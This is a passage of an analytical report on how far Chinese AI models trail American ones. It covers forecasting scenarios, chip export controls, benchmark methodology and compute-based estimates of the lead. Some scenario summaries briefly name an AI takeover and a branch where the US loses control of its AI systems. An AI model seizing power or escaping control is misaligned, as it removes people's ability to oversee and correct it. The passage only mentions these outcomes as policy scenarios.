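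The forecast also depends on when automated research takes off. The writers expected this in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, would still be well behind. If Washington keeps enforcing its controls badly, they think, America's slight lead in 2027 will shrink to almost nothing by 2030. If it enforces them strictly, America could have a strong lead until 2035 and beyond. They agree that China will be in a strong position if the take-off comes only in the 2030s, because it will have its own chips and much more electricity. So the same group forecasts a short lead, parity or a long lead, depending on how strictly Washington enforces its controls and when the take-off comes, though its published story shows only the short lead.

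The writers say they worry most about misalignment and would rather the two countries agreed to stop racing. For people who care more about the contest, they recommend strict enforcement, which would cost a few hundred million dollars. A reader commented under the piece that it was odd to leave out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, since almost all the advanced chips in the calculation come from there.

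The AI Futures Project has revised the dates in *AI 2027* more than the reasoning about China. In November 2025 it added a note saying it doesn't know when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task people can, will arrive. It had picked 2027 as the single most likely year. In 2026 it moved the other way, towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over all of a developer's coding had been late 2029, and he brought it forward.

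One of the co-authors also wrote a slower alternative, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*. In it, AI that codes better than any person arrives in 2032, and by then China can mass-produce advanced chipmaking machines. China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots and five times behind in capital and compute. The story then branches on how quickly AI improves. In one branch, the United States wins the contest and then loses control of its AI systems.

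### Starting from who gains power

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, assumed that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and asked who would end up stronger. RAND, where they work, funded the study from gifts and its own income. They read the existing literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, then rewrote them. They chose scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood because they thought governments should prepare for unlikely disasters too.

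Their grid crosses the number of leading developers with the result:

| Who gains power | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States** | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads* | *The New '90s* |
| **Its adversaries** | *Cold War 2* | *Authoritarian Advantage*, with China dominant |
| **Neither** | *The Wild Frontier*, where groups other than states may gain most | *The AGI Coup*, where AI systems take over |
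| **Nobody, because development stops** | *The Corked Bottle* | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*, where a war stops it |

One axis of this grid is a cause and the other is the outcome. War and an AI takeover therefore appear as full scenarios, though a planner working only from causes might have missed them. But the grid doesn't explain why a close race ends in an American advantage or a Chinese one. That depends on assumptions the researchers had to add to each story separately.

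The scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads is the most useful for thinking about the capability gap, because a forecaster who measured only the gap between models would miss the United States pulling ahead. Companies in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI, so the models are fairly close. Defence keeps pace with attack, so nobody can upset the military balance quickly. The United States still pulls ahead because its companies, universities and armed forces put AI to use faster and its allies help to keep chips away from China.

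Pavel and colleagues acknowledge the weakness in this. They write that it is unclear whether a technical lead gives a country any geopolitical advantage, since a fast follower might get the same benefits, though a follower without enough compute might never catch up. They do not try to resolve this, and none of their scenarios gives the gap between leader and follower in months.

They also considered a fifth result, in which the United States and its adversaries grow stronger together relative to everyone else. This was the closest the study came to a stalemate, but they merged it into the futures where one side gains, because in practice such growth tends to favour one side. The experts they interviewed had objected to describing the result as America winning or losing. The researchers warn that their scenarios may give too much weight to technology because they spoke mainly to AI specialists.

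### Three questions with two answers each

Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, when Washington began its main chip controls, so his reputation is tied to whether they work. Tal Feldman is a Yale law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) argued that people who disagree about AI policy are often assuming different futures without saying so. They proposed three questions to bring these assumptions into the open.

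They ask three questions. The first is whether AI will progress to superintelligence, which can improve itself, or stay "bounded and jagged" for a long time, hitting limits and remaining brilliant at mathematics or code but poor at judgement. The second is whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, for example by distillation or by stealing model weights, or whether the frontier depends on hardware, data and expertise that are hard to reproduce. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or investing in using AI widely, planning to copy the best models later.

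Eight possible futures follow from whether superintelligence is possible, whether AI breakthroughs are hard to copy, and whether China is racing. If all three are true, the contest becomes something like an arms race, and the United States might need a government program like the Manhattan Project. If the first two are true but China isn't racing, the United States is alone at the frontier and has to persuade other countries that it can be trusted there. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, investors won't pay for work that competitors can reproduce within months, so the United States might have to support frontier research with public money.

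Sullivan and Feldman's second question, about copying, takes the place of one about the size of the lead, because a lead lasts about as long as copying takes. They think that even a narrow lead could be decisive if it ends in superintelligence, and that without superintelligence it matters more who puts the technology to use. Their view fits the distinction between a lead and dominance better than a single threshold such as 12 months does.

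They admit that the three answers affect one another. Whether China races will depend partly on how close Beijing thinks superintelligence is and how hard it expects catching up to be. American policy can move the world from one cell to another, for instance by making copying harder. They consider how easily China could copy the United States, but not the reverse. They give one sentence to the possibility that China reaches the frontier first, and only as part of the arms race.

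### Which outcomes can appear

None of the five sets gives probabilities for its futures:

| Set | What varies | Futures | American lead | Parity | Stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US policy on chips, distillation and exports | 2 | 12 to 24 months, or a few months | No | No |
| OpenAI | US compute; US adoption | 4 | Yes, of no stated length | No | No |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Whether to slow down for safety | 2 | 3 to 6 months until the end of 2028 | Only in their later comments, for 2030 | No |
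| Pavel and colleagues | Number of leading developers; who gains power | 8 | Yes, of no stated length | Yes, as a close race | No, merged into other futures |
| Sullivan and Feldman | Speed of progress; ease of copying; whether China races | 8 | Yes, of no stated length | Implied where copying is easy | Hinted at where copying is easy |

Sullivan and Feldman come closest to supplying probabilities. They want the National Security Council to treat some worlds as likelier than others. The intelligence agencies would track signs such as how fast rivals reproduce new capabilities, and update the odds. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a most likely year for AGI but did not estimate the probability of either ending.

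Forecasters leave out possible futures when they hold an important factor fixed. Anthropic's scenarios all assume the same pace of AI progress, so none shows progress stalling and the lead ceasing to matter. OpenAI doesn't vary whether people can control AI, so all four of its scenarios are about market share. Kokotajlo and colleagues keep American chip policy fixed within their story, although they believe it could decide who dominates the 2030s. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations drew five futures by varying the speed of progress and how few developers lead it. They range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, but neither variable shows which country is ahead.

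Only the OpenAI and RAND sets include a full scenario in which China takes the lead. The other three treat that outcome as a warning or an aside, for different reasons. Anthropic thinks the chip shortage will hold China back as long as Washington acts, while Kokotajlo and colleagues think it will do so until at least the end of 2028 even if Washington does little.

The stalemate is also missing because of the drivers forecasters chose. To include one, a planner has to vary whether better AI gives a country power over its rival, for example by varying whether attackers can overcome defenders. Combining that driver with the size of the lead gives four futures, two of which are stalemates where an American lead, long or short, changes little because defences hold. None of the five sets of scenarios varies that driver. RAND's researchers did let defence keep pace with attack, but only as a background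 assumption in one scenario.

### Should Washington sell China more advanced chips?

The eight worlds can be used to stress-test a policy, such as a proposal to let Nvidia sell China chips more powerful than the H200, the most advanced chip it may now sell there. Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls in the four worlds where China is racing. The answers below for the other four are inferences from the descriptions of those worlds.

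| AI progress | Copying | China | What the contest looks like | Sell the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | An arms race in which the first to arrive may stay ahead | No. Tighten the controls as far as anyone can enforce them |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The US alone at the frontier | No. China would start racing once the US succeeded, and would already have the chips |
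| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Dangerous AI spreads, and defences matter most | Depends on why copying is easy |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead | Probably not, since the chips would make it briefer |
| Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation | No, but don't hinder sales to other countries |
| Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead | Probably yes, since there is little to lose |
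| Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread AI around the world | Perhaps. Controls do little and could backfire |
| Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Something like the competition over 5G networks | Yes |

The answer differs most clearly between the two worlds where AI is bounded and China is racing. Each chip withheld slows China down if copying is hard, but if copying is easy, the controls achieve little and may lose American companies customers. So people who agree about how powerful AI will become and what China wants can still disagree about chip controls because they disagree about how easy copying is.

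Asia Society argues that the controls have failed to keep the gap open, because the gap shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening them. That would fit the scenarios in which copying is easy. But other estimates of the present gap are longer, including ChinaTalk's six to seven months, and the timing doesn't show what the gap would have been without the controls.

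The value of American controls also depends on why copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman point out that the controls are essentially useless if China has good chips of its own. If China is relying on distillation and theft, they still give the US some time, and a few months could matter a great deal in a world heading for superintelligence. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be about twice as far behind without drafting, which suggests that much of the copying depends on distillation and theft.

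The table probably rates chip sales too favorably in the race to spread AI. Copying a model may be easy, but running it for millions of foreign customers takes chips, and China is short of them. More Nvidia chips would let Alibaba and Huawei sell more AI in the countries Washington is trying to win. But Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to move to Huawei's. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips China could make for itself.

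A planner still has to combine the eight answers. As an illustration, suppose the chances are 30% for superintelligence, 40% for hard copying and 70% for a racing China, and that the three are independent. The most likely world, at 29%, has bounded AI, easy copying and a racing China, and selling looks tolerable there. The worlds that lean towards selling total 50%, those that lean against it total 37%, and the one undecided world has the remaining 13%, so a planner who went by the largest total would sell.

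Suppose that selling gains one unit where it is right and loses one unit where it is wrong, except in the arms race, where it loses more. The arms race has a probability of only 8%, but selling is a mistake overall if the loss there is more than about 2.6 times the usual gain. That threshold rises to about 13 times if the chance of superintelligence is 10%. If the chance is 50%, selling is a mistake even when the loss is no bigger than elsewhere. Much of the disagreement over chip sales may therefore be disagreement about how likely superintelligence is. The independence assumption also makes selling look better than it should, because China is more likely to race if superintelligence looks close, which raises the probability of the arms race above 8%.

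Sullivan and Feldman would add a test of whether Washington can reverse the policy if it has guessed the wrong world. Washington can approve a sale next month that it refuses today, but it can't get chips back from a Chinese data centre. This is a good argument for waiting, but it is weaker if refusing also has an irreversible effect. Nvidia's Jensen Huang claims that it does, because it pushes China to build its own industry. But the push no longer comes mainly from Washington. In a January 2026 follow-up reprinted by NetEase, OpenAI's team cited reports that Beijing was limiting Western chips in new data centres and subsidising Chinese chips, policies it could continue whatever the United States offered to sell.

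## How far behind are Chinese models, and how is that measured?

Published estimates of how far Chinese models trail US models in 2026 range from a couple of weeks to ten months. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tests and the method of converting score differences into months.

### Turning scores into months

To express a lead in months, an analyst needs the leader's past test scores as well as current ones. The capability gap is backward-looking because it measures how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. Almost all published figures are also backward-looking. A forward-looking gap runs from the release of the leader's current best model until the follower matches it, so it is a forecast that depends on how fast the follower improves.

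Measuring either gap requires a single score for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index calculates one using item response theory, a method from exam design used to compare students who took different exams. Epoch estimates the ability a model needs to score 50% on each benchmark, and how steeply scores rise with ability. It then finds the ability score that best fits all of a model's results.

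GLM-5.1, from the Beijing company Z.ai, came out on 7 April 2026 and scores 149.94 in the table Epoch AI published in May. The first American model at that level was OpenAI's GPT-5, which scores 150.00 and came out on 7 August 2025. The backward-looking gap was therefore eight months when GLM-5.1 came out.

Epoch AI's own rule gives a shorter gap of 4.6 months. Its comparison of the two countries treats scores within one point as equal and measures the gap from the last day when the best American model was no better than the best Chinese one. That day came in November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.45. American developers had had a model as good as GLM-5.1 for eight months, but the rule counts only the time they had had a clearly better one.

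The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that frontier models arrive in jumps, so counting from the older model overstates the lag and counting from the newer one understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines through each country's best models, though this hides any sudden change of pace.

The target for the forward-looking gap on 7 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March and scores 157.73, 7.8 points more than GLM-5.1. If Chinese models gain 14 points a year, about the pace scaling01 fitted for Moonshot, the Beijing maker of the Kimi models, they need nearly seven more months to match it. Counted from GPT-5.4 Pro's release, the forward-looking gap is then almost eight months. At 10 points a year, the gap is more than ten months.

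A month of lag can also represent very different amounts of ability. The longest lag in Epoch's data is the 14 months between GPT-4's release and May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook it. The frontier had hardly moved in that time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, scores only about four points more than GPT-4. In early 2026, by Epoch's count, the best downloadable models were four months behind on average, a difference of eight points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

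### The main estimates

Epoch applied its rule to every day since 2023, with data up to December 2025, and found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap stayed between four and 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

These figures are less reliable than they look because Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in. In the December data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 2.2 points below OpenAI's o3. In the May 2026 data, they are 0.8 points apart, which counts as a tie. Applying Epoch's rule to 1 December 2025 gives a gap of about seven and a half months with the older scores and about four months with the newer ones. The apparent narrowing from seven months to four may therefore be partly due to rescoring.

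The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so the department has a stake in how well Chinese labs appear to be doing. The method is still good, because CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing any results, covered five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and included two tests whose questions aren't public.

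CAISI also uses a simpler form of item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI converts ability to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the test, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance.

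Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as well at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published figures only for the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which take dozens of steps, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network attacks,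 falling behind a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier. The institute trusts the network results less because it has fewer of them.

Stanford's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, is the outlier. It found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and called the gap "effectively closed". The percentage means very little because Arena ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings predicts results. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the 2.7% without changing a single vote. If the leader has about 1,500 points, 2.7% is about 40 points, and voters would pick its answer about 56% of the time. That preference is real but small, and it doesn't show how many months ahead the American model is.

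### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and for a few days many people thought the gap had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building web pages). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third in the world. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI".

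scaling01 calculated how far behind it was on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 fell between two Anthropic models released 49 and 37 days earlier, so the gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months. On a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which scaling01 computed from the results available in the first days, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

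The official test of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking. It gave each model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measured how far the model could turn them into working attacks. The best American models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, the American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17, although it finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11.

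The institutes did not estimate the gap in months, and they could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a gap of a few weeks. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put the model at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six. The model had fallen to ninth place by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

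That fall shows how much the date of a measurement matters. The gap drops on the day a Chinese lab releases a better model and then grows by a month every month until the next one. CAISI's figures describe a new Chinese model at its release, when the gap is smallest. Epoch's average also includes the days between releases.

### Readings from the autumn

Estimates since September conflict. Mozilla, the non-profit that makes Firefox, estimated a gap of 4.4 months between open and closed models using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its data stop on 1 September. Mozilla also found that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about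 eleven months.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The figure, from Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, is based on a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Like Stanford's percentage, it does not measure the gap in time.

Other autumn results look worse for China. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry applies Epoch's method to hacking tests alone and finds that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

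Those last two scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Its headline figure of nine months is a projection of how far behind Chinese labs might fall if they lose access to rented American chips and to distillation. The article also treats Epoch's result, which covers only hacking, as a measure of general ability. Artificial Analysis had just changed its set of tests, so the 18-point difference doesn't show how much ground Kimi has lost since July. ChinaTalk's December estimate of six to seven months is the most recent one for general ability.

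### Why the estimates disagree

Three groups measured DeepSeek V4 Pro and found different gaps. It was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, five months behind on the British institute's short hacking tasks, and about eight months behind on CAISI's full set of tests.

Part of the reason is that strong models get similar scores on easy tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 96% on a set of school competition problems and GPT-5.5 got 99%. Scores that close to the maximum can't show a large difference in ability. On a test of translating whole programs from one programming language to another, DeepSeek got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Arena's votes have a similar problem, since any good model can now answer most people's questions well.

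The tests also go out of date when frontier models develop a new kind of skill. On the tests of the time, China seemed to have caught up in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o. But in September OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first of the models that reason at length before answering. SemiAnalysis describes how that release changed which benchmarks were used and reopened the gap.

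Developers can also train models to do well on widely reported tests, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thought Kimi K3's brittleness suggested this practice. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, but there is independent evidence. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions are harder to train on. It measures the gap as the number of months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach a given score. The gap was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones, and it had been growing on both since January 2025. The results were basically the same when only Chinese open models were compared with closed ones.

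Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls subtle benchmaxxing (tuning models to score well on benchmarks) the industry standard and says that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are losing on. The difference between public and private tests therefore doesn't prove that only Chinese labs tune their models. But if all labs tuned equally and gained equally from it, the gap would be the same on both kinds of test, so the difference suggests that the open developers tune more or gain more from it.

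The gaps measured on private tests may also be too large. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which can make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. If that access inflated its scores, American models would seem to have reached a given level sooner than they did, which would lengthen the measured gap. The true gap in general ability probably lies between the public and private figures.

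Several of the estimates compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. This made little difference for most of 2025 and 2026 because almost all of the leading Chinese models were open and the best American ones were closed. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, while Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2. The two comparisons will give different results if Chinese companies start keeping their best models closed. Alibaba's Qwen 4, which customers can only use through the company's servers, is a step in that direction.

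The gap also varies by skill. Kimi K3 was at the frontier in web design and in writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, several months behind in general ability, and further behind in hacking and hard mathematics. Web design matters to companies choosing a supplier, but hacking and AI research skills matter more to the military and safety arguments about 2028. Kimi K3's results on those are mixed, since it trails in hacking but low-level chip code, one of its strongest skills, is useful in AI research.

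In the hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the institutes also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3 did not refuse the same tasks. A criminal choosing between the publicly available versions might therefore find the Chinese model more useful, even if it is several months behind.

Efficiency and price affect the comparison in opposite directions. scaling01 thinks the gap is larger than the scores suggest because American models need less reasoning to do the same work, which matters when chips are scarce. But Chinese models are cheaper to buy. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, the British institute paid $12.50 a task for Opus 4.5 and, at list prices, would have paid $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices include profit margins and perhaps subsidies, so they don't show how much computing each model used. Still, for a customer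 with a fixed budget, Chinese models may be closer to American ones than the capability gap implies.

### Models the public can't use

All of these estimates date a model from its release, but developers have their models earlier, sometimes much earlier. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected partners got it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, which has about the same estimated ECI score, in June. An estimate based only on publicly available models would date that level of ability three and a half months too late.

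Holding back a model doesn't affect the backward-looking gap until a Chinese model reaches its level. If a Chinese lab matched Fable 5 in early December 2026, the gap would be six months counting from Fable 5's release, eight from the release to partners, and more than nine from the first use inside Anthropic. For hacking or AI research, the longest gap is arguably the right one, because Anthropic's staff could use the model for those purposes from the first day.

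In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were both holding back finished models because the legal position on releasing them was unclear. If so, Kimi K3 looked close to the frontier partly because the best American models were not public. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, and nobody outside those labs knows how good they are. But scaling01 thinks American labs test for safety much more thoroughly, which could delay their releases by another month. Comparing public models therefore probably understates the American lead, by an amount that varies with each release.

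### The gap in December 2026

| Source | What it compares | When | Backward-looking gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | All models, general ability | Average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, 17 benchmarks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 6 on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
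| CAISI | GLM-5.2, four fields | June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, general ability | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 on the ECI |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking only | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese models, general ability | December 2026 | 6 to 7 |

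For publicly available models, this evidence supports a gap of about five to nine months, with six or seven the best guess. Most estimates near four months predate the autumn's American releases or rely on public benchmarks. Estimates of eight months or more come from tests that are harder to train on, so they deserve more weight, though they may be a little high.

The US lead is short, but the only evidence for parity is votes, single benchmarks and an index on which Kimi K3 did well for some weeks in July. No current measurement puts the lead as high as 12 months. Adding two or three months for unreleased models would bring the highest private-benchmark figure barely to 12 months, and the central guess to eight to ten. Anthropic's good scenario therefore needs the present lead to grow by at least a few months, and by more than a year to reach the top of its range.

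The forward-looking gap is probably longer than the backward-looking one. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI. Trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai, fitted in July, reach that score at the end of December 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released the model to its partners. The trend line for Chinese models as a whole reaches it in March 2027, 11 months after that release.

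## What would make a lead of 12 to 24 months possible, and would it last?

Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, so the gap would have to almost double to reach even 12 months, the bottom of Anthropic's range. If the gap is now seven months, the best Chinese models match the American models of about May 2026. A 12-month lead in December 2028 would mean that Chinese labs had reached the American level of December 2027. They would have made 19 months of American progress in 24 months, which is about four-fifths of the American pace. A 24-month lead would mean that they had only reached today's American level. That is seven months of progress in 24 months, or less than a third of the American pace.

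The closest thing to a calculation behind Anthropic's range is an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that campaigns for tighter chip controls.

### From chips to months

According to ChinaTalk, IFP bases its estimate of the American lead on compute. The top American labs can use about 16 times as much as the top Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, IFP infers that this advantage should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then estimates that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the measured one.

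80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast script from the careers charity, describes the same effect as giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The two descriptions agree if every doubling of the compute ratio is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months comes to 3.25 months per doubling. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months. As a formula:

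Lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio) − months regained by drafting

These ratios are calculated from this rule, and IFP has not published them as forecasts. If Chinese labs gained nothing from drafting, a 12-month lead would take 13 times their compute and a 24-month lead about 170 times. If drafting continued to cut the lead by 6.5 months, the ratios would be about 50 and 670. The 24-month lead at the top of Anthropic's range always needs 13 times as much compute as the 12-month lead at the bottom, because the extra 12 months take another 3.7 doublings.

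At today's ratio of 16, stopping all drafting would produce a lead of 13 months, and halving it would produce just under 10. The other way to lengthen the lead is to raise the ratio. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies make 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China does, but that legal sales, smuggling, rented chips and orders placed with foreign chipmakers through front companies reduce the US advantage in usable compute to about 10 times. If Chinese labs had only Chinese chips, the rule would give a lead of 12 to 15 months with drafting at full strength and 18 to 22 months without it. Either policy, carried out completely, would therefore just about reach the bottom of Anthropic's range, and both together would probably fall short of the top.

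### Three ways to fit the same gap

ChinaTalk calls IFP's evidence scarce, and neither it nor 80,000 Hours gives an error range. The fit with the measured gap is also weaker support than it looks, because anyone free to choose both numbers can match a single measurement. Thirteen months minus 6.5 gives the measured 6.5 months, but so do 20 minus 13.5 and 8.5 minus 2.

IFP has also used different figures. Its 2026 report on automated AI research says that a tenfold advantage in compute now gives the United States a lead of about eight months. Stopping distillation would add about seven more, according to an estimate from American industry, which wants the government to act against distillation. Together, these figures make a tenfold ratio worth 15 months, or 4.5 months per doubling. IFP also says that a ratio well over 100 would add "several months" and that the lead might exceed two years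 in the best case. Under the 3.25-month rule, the extra factor of ten would add about 11 months to the 15, for a similar total of roughly 26 months.

The table shows the multiple of China's compute that the United States would need under each set of numbers. The last row is an invented case for readers who think drafting is worth only two months.

| Assumptions | 12 months, no drafting | 12 months, drafting continues | 24 months, no drafting | 24 months, drafting continues |
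|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, drafting 6.5 | 13 | 50 | 170 | 670 |
| 10 times the compute is worth 15 months, drafting 7 | 6 | 18 | 40 | 120 |
| 16 times the compute is worth 8.5 months, drafting 2 | 50 | 95 | 2,500 | 4,800 |

The last row implies that doubts about distillation weaken more than Anthropic's case for banning it. If Chinese labs get little help from American models and are still only six or seven months behind with a sixteenth of the compute, then compute must matter less than IFP thinks, and a long lead is much harder to reach by any policy.

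*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-writer Scott Alexander, uses a more generous rule, under which a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. Two years is hard to reconcile with the measured gap, because drafting would have to offset well over a year of that lead.

The timing of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 fits the IFP rule. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of OpenAI's o1, though the figure for o1 is a guess. Under the rule, a tenfold compute shortage adds 10.8 months to a lag and drafting removes 6.5, so R1 should have followed o1 by about four months. It came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's preview of o1. This is weak evidence for the rule, because it is a single case and IFP used DeepSeek's experiments with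 R1 to set its figure for distillation.

### What a doubling depends on

If a follower uses the same methods as the leader but has a sixteenth of the compute, its lag is the time the leader needed to increase its own effective compute 16-fold. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so a method that halves the compute needed for a result doubles effective compute. IFP's figure of 13 months implies that the leader's effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, from more chips and better algorithms together.

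The same compute advantage gives a shorter lead when progress is faster. IFP's report says that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If the chips used in training also tripled each year, effective compute would grow 30-fold a year, and a 16-fold compute advantage would give a lead of less than 10 months instead of 13.

Anthropic added to this problem in December 2026 when it said that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. The effect on the lead depends on who gets the algorithms. If they reach Chinese labs within months, as Anthropic has complained, then most of the progress is shared, each doubling of chips adds less time to the lead, and a 24-month lead is out of reach at any chip ratio anyone expects. If American labs can keep their methods secret, Chinese labs are short of algorithms as well as chips, and the lead could be longer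 than the rule gives, but it would depend as much on security as on export controls.

This is still compatible with Anthropic's belief that compute comes first. Epoch AI reports that AI labs spend most of their compute budget on experiments, such as tests of new algorithms, rather than on final training runs.

IFP's estimate is also weak because it depends on which compute ratio is used. AI Futures Project's figures for the two countries' shares of the world's compute give a ratio of five. With IFP's rule and its figure for drafting, that ratio would put Chinese models one month behind, which is clearly wrong. The estimate works only with IFP's original ratio, which compares the top labs. The gap could therefore change if a country's chips were split among more or fewer labs, even if no chips crossed a border.

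China is better placed than the United States to make such a change. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes the country's competitive models to its ability to give a few high-priority projects enough compute despite an overall shortage. The trade-off is fewer companies at the frontier, fewer models in training at once and less capacity to serve customers. If Beijing pooled its chips as far as AI Futures Project imagines, leaving the leading American project with only twice as much compute, the American advantage would be worth about three months under the rule, before any drafting.

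Pooling may get harder as training runs grow. RAND estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. The rule doesn't include a limit on how large a cluster a lab can build, so it may understate the lead at very high ratios.

### Can Chinese labs make up for missing chips?

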